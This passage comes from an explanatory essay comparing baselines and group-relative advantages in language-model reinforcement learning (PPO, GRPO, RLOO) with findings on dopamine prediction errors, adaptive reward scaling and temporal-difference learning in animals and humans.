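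The repair is incomplete. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) finds that critics distinguish between responses but don't track how value changes within a response. Kazemnejad and colleagues had reported a similar result two years earlier. At each step, *EVPO* (2026) uses the critic as the baseline if the critic's predictions explain some of the variation in rewards, and the batch average otherwise.

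### Equal variance, different policies

None of these comparisons separates the effect of accuracy from that of variance. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) held the variance fixed and changed only the baseline. The baselines b* + ½ and b* − ½ are equally far from the minimum-variance baseline b*, so they give the same variance. If reducing variance were all that mattered, they should work equally well.

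Their learner chooses among three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and initially takes the worst one 88% of the time. It uses the natural policy gradient, which in this case divides each update by the probability of the action taken, so rare actions cause large changes. Over 15 runs with each baseline, all of those with b* + ½ reached the best action, while some with b* − ½ settled permanently on the action worth 0.7.

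Suppose the learner has reached a policy that takes the middle action 90% of the time and each of the others 5%. Then b* is about 0.505 and the value is 0.68. The table shows how much the score of the action just taken changes under each baseline, before multiplying by the learning rate.

| Baseline | After the best action (5%) | After the middle action (90%) | After the worst action (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
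| b* − ½ ≈ 0.005 | +19.9 | +0.77 | −0.1 |
| b* ≈ 0.505 | +9.9 | +0.22 | −10.1 |
| Value = 0.68 | +6.4 | +0.02 | −13.6 |
| b* + ½ ≈ 1.005 | −0.1 | −0.34 | −20.1 |

All four baselines give the same average change in the policy. But the low baseline, like the baseline of 0 in the earlier two-action example, makes the middle action more likely each time the learner takes it, so the learner may never try the best action again. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. The high baseline makes the learner less likely to repeat the action it has just taken, so it keeps trying alternatives.

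Even b* can fail this way when it lies below the second-best reward, as it does here. Chung and colleagues prove that in this problem the baseline with the least variance can lead to a suboptimal policy, while one with more variance reaches the best policy with probability 1. They saw a similar pattern in a four-room maze with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1. With a baseline of b* − 1, the learner got stuck on a policy that reached no goal.

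The result contradicts the expectation that only variance matters, but it doesn't show that a more accurate estimate is better either. In the table, b* + ½ is 0.33 away from the value, almost twice as far as b*, yet it is the safer choice. An estimate that is too high has different consequences from one that is too low by the same amount, and neither squared error nor variance captures this difference. Subtracting the value worked in all the bandit runs, which Chung and colleagues attribute to the value usually lying above b* as the policy improves. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that the value baseline makes the natural policy gradient converge to the best policy, even though the variance remains unbounded. The baseline does this by making the updates less aggressive.

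These proofs concern small problems and natural gradients. For the ordinary policy gradient with two actions, Chung and colleagues prove that the learner does eventually find the better action, though it can remain stuck for a long time. Language model training also differs in that it starts from a well-trained policy and averages many completions per update.

The bandit suggests why better estimates have brought only modest gains on tasks with rewards of 0 and 1. A baseline between the best reward and the second best protects the learner, as in Williams's two-action case. When the only rewards are 0 and 1, the leave-one-out mean stays within that range however inaccurate it is, so it never gives a correct completion a negative advantage or a wrong one a positive one. With graded rewards, a baseline can fall below a mediocre reward, and training then reinforces the completion that earned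 it, as happened when the group mean was used with CoRPO's milder failures.

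## Does the comparison with dopamine survive without a critic?

In the standard account of dopamine, the brain has something like a critic, which learns how much reward to expect. GRPO and RLOO have no critic, so at most part of this account can apply to them.

| Feature | Dopamine neurons | Group-relative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | Firing rises if the reward is better than expected and falls if it is worse | Positive above the mean, negative below it |
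| Fully expected reward | Almost no response | 0 if all completions earn the same reward |
| Reach | One signal adjusts many synapses | One number adjusts all the parameters |
| Earliest predictive cue | The response moves to the cue | Nothing happens at the prompt |
| Timing | Firing dips when an expected reward fails to arrive | None |
| Source of the expectation | Earlier trials | The same group |

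Advantages and dopamine responses match closely in sign. According to *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, the same amount of juice can raise or lower a neuron's firing, depending on whether the monkey expected less or more. Likewise, a reward of 0.5 gives a positive advantage in a group that averages 0.3 and a negative one in a group that averages 0.7. The sizes match less well. A neuron's firing rate can't fall below zero, which leaves little room below its normal rate, whereas a negative advantage can be as large as a positive one. *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Encode a Quantitative Reward Prediction Error Signal* reports a quantitative match only for outcomes that were better than expected.

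Lindsey, Markowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning*, describe how one signal could adjust many connections. They model learning in the striatum, a major target of dopamine neurons, with the rule

Δw = f(δ) × y × x

where w is the strength of a synapse, x and y are the activities of the sending and receiving neurons, and δ is the dopamine level relative to normal. REINFORCE has the same form, with the advantage in place of f(δ) and the parameter's gradient in place of y × x. The brain's version is less uniform. In striatal neurons that promote actions, active synapses grow stronger when dopamine rises, but in those that suppress actions they grow stronger when it falls.

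### What the advantage lacks

When juice follows a light on a quarter of trials, the errors when the juice is due match the unscaled advantages in the running example. But if the light comes without warning, a trained animal also has a TD error of +0.25 when it appears, and GRPO has no counterpart to that error. The animal can use that error to learn about whatever came before the light, or to reinforce an action that made the light appear. GRPO would have no use for such an error, because a language model doesn't choose its prompts and so has no earlier action to reinforce.

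When a trained monkey gets juice later than expected, its dopamine neurons fire less at the usual time and more when the juice arrives. In GRPO, a grade has the same effect whether grading takes a second or an hour.

*Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Encode a Quantitative Reward Prediction Error Signal* describes the dopamine response as the current reward minus a weighted average of previous rewards. That weighted average is the running average used in reinforcement comparison. Other experiments show that the expectation also depends on what the animal has learned about particular cues. In one, experimenters repeatedly presented a new stimulus with an established reward cue and gave no reward, until the animal learned that the new stimulus meant no reward. After that, the missing reward no longer reduced firing, and an unexpected reward produced a strong burst. GRPO could estimate the average reward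 for such a pair of cues by taking new samples, but it keeps no record of what either cue predicts.

There is also some doubt about which expectation dopamine neurons subtract. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* models dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum while animals choose between left and right. When the stimulus appears, the modelled signal is the average of the predicted rewards for the two choices, weighted by how likely each choice is. This average is the value of the stimulus, and the group mean estimates the same quantity for a prompt. At the outcome, however, the model subtracts the reward predicted for the choice the animal made. In that region, the error would be closer to Turner and Einhorn's action-conditioned error than to an advantage.

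### Dopamine responses also adapt to the spread of rewards

Dividing by the standard deviation might seem to take GRPO further from biology, but dopamine neurons do something similar. Tobler, Fiorillo and Schultz (2005), in *Adaptive Coding of Reward Value by Dopamine Neurons*, recorded from monkeys that had learned what different pictures predicted. As Möller, Manohar and Bogacz (2022), in *Uncertainty–guided learning with scaled prediction errors in the basal ganglia*, describe the experiment, each of three pictures was followed by juice half the time, and the amount depended on the picture:

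| Juice, if it came | Expected juice | Error when it came | Standard deviation | Error ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 ml | 0.025 ml | 0.025 ml | 0.025 ml | 1 |
| 0.15 ml | 0.075 ml | 0.075 ml | 0.075 ml | 1 |
| 0.5 ml | 0.25 ml | 0.25 ml | 0.25 ml | 1 |

The errors differ by up to a factor of ten, but the neurons responded about equally to all three amounts. GRPO's scaled advantages likewise stay the same if every reward is multiplied by ten.

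This experiment can't show whether the neurons adapt to the standard deviation or to the range of possible rewards, because the two grew in proportion. Rothenhoefer and colleagues separated them by using a uniform and a bell-shaped distribution with the same range. The same prediction error produced a stronger response under the distribution with the smaller standard deviation, which scaling by range can't explain.

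Diederen, Spencer and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Prediction Error Coding in the Human Midbrain and Striatum*, looked for the same effect in people. Participants in a brain scanner predicted each reward in a series, then saw the actual one. The rewards came from distributions with standard deviations of 5, 10 or 15, each combined with two means. A symbol showed whether the spread was small, medium or large, but participants had to learn its exact size.

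Activity in the midbrain and the ventral striatum rose more steeply with the prediction error when the standard deviation was 5 than when it was 10 or 15. After Diederen and colleagues removed what scaled and unscaled errors had in common, the scaled errors still tracked midbrain activity, but the unscaled ones did not. People whose brain responses adapted more also made more accurate predictions, with correlations of about 0.4 in both regions.

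A brain scanner measures blood oxygen, not dopamine, so a later experiment used drugs. In *Dopamine Modulates Adaptive Prediction Error Coding in the Human Midbrain and Striatum*, Diederen, Ziauddeen and colleagues (2017) gave 22 volunteers sulpiride, which blocks one type of dopamine receptor. Another 20 took bromocriptine, which activates that receptor, and 21 took a placebo. All did the same prediction task. Sulpiride weakened the scaling of prediction errors in both brain regions and made predictions less accurate, while bromocriptine had no significant effect. This supports a role for dopamine in the scaling. But sulpiride's effect on accuracy did not depend on the standard deviation of the rewards, so we can't be sure that people predicted worse because their errors were scaled less.

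### How a stored standard deviation differs from a group's

Möller and colleagues propose a learning rule that would produce such responses. The learner stores an estimate m of the average reward and an estimate s of its standard deviation. After each reward r, it computes a scaled error and uses it to update both:

δ = (r − m) / s

m becomes m + α_m δ

s becomes s + α_s (δ² − 1)

where α_m and α_s are learning rates. If the estimates are right, δ² averages 1, so s stays about the same. If errors are larger than expected, s rises.

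Suppose juice follows a light a quarter of the time, and the learner has reached m = 0.25 and s = 0.43. When juice arrives, δ is 1.73, the same as the advantage GRPO assigns to a correct completion in the running example. With α_m = 0.1 and α_s = 0.01, m rises by 0.17 and s by 0.02. When no juice arrives, δ is −0.58, so m falls by 0.058 and s by 0.007. Trials without juice are three times as common, so the changes cancel on average.

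The earlier objection was that using a scaled error this way could raise an expectation above any reward in the group. The model avoids this by treating α_m as an amount of reward instead of a fraction, corresponding to how far the true average typically drifts from one trial to the next. In the group with seven rewards of 0.50 and one of 0.51, with a drift of 0.0003 per trial, the scaled error of 2.65 would raise the expectation by 0.0008. An ordinary Rescorla–Wagner learner with a learning rate of 0.1 would raise it by almost the same amount.

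Dividing by s then makes the learner change its estimate by a smaller fraction of the error when rewards are noisy, as it should, because a single noisy reward is weak evidence about the average. Möller and colleagues simulated rewards whose average drifted by about 1 per trial. With a single setting, the model predicted about as well at every noise level above 1 as a Rescorla–Wagner learner with the best learning rate for that level. At high noise levels it also came close to the Kalman filter, a standard engineering method that is optimal for such signals but must be given the noise level in advance.

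GRPO's divisor is the standard deviation of rewards in one small group, so it varies by chance. At a true success rate of 0.25, a group of eight has exactly one correct completion 27% of the time and four 9% of the time. A correct completion gets an advantage of +2.65 in the first case and +1.00 in the second, although the prompt and the policy are the same. With a stored mean of 0.25 and a stored standard deviation of 0.43, it would get +1.73 in both. Diederen and colleagues found in 2016 that adaptation to the spread of rewards was stronger in late trials than in early ones in the midbrain, as we would expect if the brain learns the spread gradually. In the ventral striatum, though, adaptation was equally strong throughout.

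Second, GRPO's divisor depends on the outcome it scales, which is how scaling reversed the sign of the average advantage in the forecasting example. A standard deviation stored before the outcome could not cause this reversal, because it would be the same whether or not the event happened. The monkey data therefore support dividing errors by a learned standard deviation, but not by one computed from the rewards being compared.

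### Can animals learn a policy without learning values?

The comparison might work better if animals also learned policies directly. In *Value-free reinforcement learning*, Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021) review behavioural and neural findings that they think are easier to explain with policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE, than with learned values. On this view, an animal can become more likely to press a lever without storing an estimate of the value of pressing it.

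Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, reply that policy-gradient methods aren't really value-free. These methods need a value to evaluate an action, though not to choose it. In REINFORCE, the reward that follows an action is a one-sample estimate of the action's value. Fox and Loewenstein call such values "volatile" because the learner doesn't keep them from one episode to the next. GRPO's rewards and group means fit this description well.

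They add that a learner with no stored values isn't necessarily simpler. It has fewer things to learn, but it must remember whole sequences of actions until it can judge them, whereas TD learning can update after every step. A computer can easily hold eight completions in memory, but an animal usually can't return to exactly the same situation and try eight responses with its brain unchanged. Its case is more like a group with one response, where the group mean is useless as a baseline, so it needs to get its baseline from memory.

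Song, Yang and Wang (2017), in *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks*, built an artificial learner of this kind. They used REINFORCE to train one neural network to make decisions and trained a second to predict the reward, using its prediction as the baseline. In one task, modelled on experiments with monkeys, the decision network had to wait for a signal and then choose left or right based on noisy evidence. It earned 1 for a correct choice, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for responding too early. Networks for this task started from random connections and reached the target performance in about 7,000 trials.

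Song and colleagues trained the value network to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and the total reward that actually followed, so it didn't bootstrap. Without the value network, the decision network sometimes still learned, but much less reliably. After training, the decision network could do the task alone. They note that some brain regions also seem necessary for learning a task but not for performing it, and that the value network's activity in an economic choice task closely resembled recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex.

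The study by Song and colleagues is a simulation, so it can't show that brains use REINFORCE, but it shows that a learner can handle typical laboratory tasks with a prediction error that involves no bootstrapping. In this respect it supports the comparison with GRPO, although its baseline is a learned prediction and not a group mean. The value network also received the chosen action as input. Song and colleagues acknowledge that if its predictions became perfect too early, the errors would vanish before the policy was optimal. The action-conditioned error has the same drawback, though it caused no trouble in their tasks.

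The closest biological parallel to comparing a completion with others for the same prompt comes from experiments in which people see what they would have received from the option they rejected. *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making* reports that activity in the human striatum rose with the chosen outcome minus the unchosen one, and fell as the expected difference between them grew. The signal therefore reflected a comparison with an alternative from the same trial, as in GRPO, but also subtracted a learned expectation.

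### Dopamine as a learning rate

*Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (Coddington, Lindo and Dudman, 2023) tested policy learning in mice. Nine thirsty mice heard a half-second tone and received sweetened water a second after it ended. The water came whatever the mice did, but over 800 trials they learned to prepare for it and collect it faster. A model based on REINFORCE fitted this behaviour significantly better than a value-learning model with the same number of free parameters.

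They then built a more detailed model, which compares how quickly the mouse collected the water with how quickly it should have done so under its current policy. This difference, the performance error, determines the direction of learning. A separate signal, modelled on dopamine, sets the size of the update. In the REINFORCE update, dopamine would correspond to the learning rate and the performance error to the advantage.

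Mice with larger dopamine responses to water in the first 100 trials were slower to collect it at the end of training (r = 0.81). If dopamine were the error that drives improvement, we would expect larger early responses to go with better learning.

Coddington and colleagues tested the idea directly in a second experiment. They used light to activate genetically modified neurons (optogenetics), which roughly doubled the dopamine response to water. One group of mice received this boost only on trials when they had licked in anticipation, and the other only on trials when they hadn't. If dopamine reinforces whatever the animal has just done, the first group should have licked more than the second, but it licked less (P = 0.002).

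The learning-rate account explains this result. A mouse that has prepared well expects to collect the water quickly, so performance errors are, by the model's estimate, more often negative on trials with anticipatory licking. Boosting dopamine on those trials makes the mouse learn more from disappointing outcomes. The groups had only five and six mice, and the explanation relies on performance errors inferred from behaviour. Much stronger stimulation reversed the effect and increased licking, which Coddington and colleagues attribute to large doses of dopamine also acting as an error signal.

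Behaviour alone often can't distinguish a scaled error from a changed learning rate, because halving either has the same effect on the update. Diederen and colleagues make this point about their own task, and it also applies to GRPO. They favoured the scaled-error explanation because the brain activity that tracked the learning rate did not vary with the standard deviation.

### The case for temporal-difference errors

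In another experiment, Coddington and colleagues followed a flash of light with dopamine stimulation about as strong as the response to a natural reward. According to the TD account, dopamine neurons should eventually respond to the light. After five sessions of about 150 trials, ten mice showed no such response.

Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, got a different result. They trained mice for up to 30 days, following an odour with dopamine stimulation on 75% of trials. They set the stimulation strength to match the dopamine response to a drop of water. In five mice, three signs of a TD error gradually appeared. Dopamine rose at the odour, dipped when the stimulation did not come, and rose less when the stimulation was expected. The responses to the odour and to the missing stimulation were about 5% as large as the response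 to unexpected water. An effect that small could easily have gone unnoticed in a shorter experiment, so the two results may not conflict.

Campbell and colleagues also looked for the circuit that computes the error. Dopamine had strengthened the odour responses of D1 neurons, a type of striatal neuron, and these responses then behaved like a stored prediction of reward. When they activated D1 neurons directly in untrained mice, dopamine rose as the activity began, settled below its normal level while the activity was steady, and dipped as the activity ended.

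The TD formula implies that, with no reward, the error is positive when the prediction jumps up and negative when it drops. If the prediction stays at V̂, the error is −(1 − γ) V̂, which is slightly negative when the discount factor γ is below 1. A model with a single temporal difference accounted for 81% of the variation in dopamine release in data it had not been fitted to, and more complicated models did no better.

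They then trained mice with real water and temporarily silenced part of the striatum with a drug. The dopamine response to expected water rose sharply, while the response to unexpected water didn't change. This is strong evidence that the brain subtracts a stored expectation, since disabling a region that helps store it made the response to an expected reward more like the response to an unexpected one.

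The work does not settle how dopamine guides behaviour. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) quotes the neuroscientist Kauê Costa, who says the case would be stronger if the stimulation changed the animals' choices. Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed a rival theory in which dopamine marks causal relations between events, says the findings don't rule it out. Naoshige Uchida, the senior researcher, doesn't claim that all reward learning depends on TD errors or even on dopamine.

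### Which parts of the comparison each account supports

Campbell and colleagues mainly explain how the dopamine signal arises, while Coddington and colleagues tested how a dopamine boost of roughly natural size affects behaviour. The two accounts disagree about which factor in the REINFORCE update dopamine resembles.

If dopamine is a TD error, it plays the role of the advantage. The closest match in language model training is then PPO with a bootstrapping critic, because dopamine and PPO would both produce an error whenever the prediction changes. A group-relative advantage would correspond to the sum of these errors over a whole completion. GRPO matches dopamine better at the moment of reward in a simple task. Once a monkey has seen a picture that is followed by juice half the time, the only remaining error is the juice received minus the juice expected, and RLOO estimates the same difference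 between received and expected reward for a completion.

If dopamine sets the learning rate, it no longer resembles the advantage, even though the animal learns by something like REINFORCE. The advantage would instead resemble the performance error, which also subtracts an expectation. Dopamine's nearest counterpart in GRPO would be the factor of one over the standard deviation, because it changes the size of a group's update without determining which completions become more likely.
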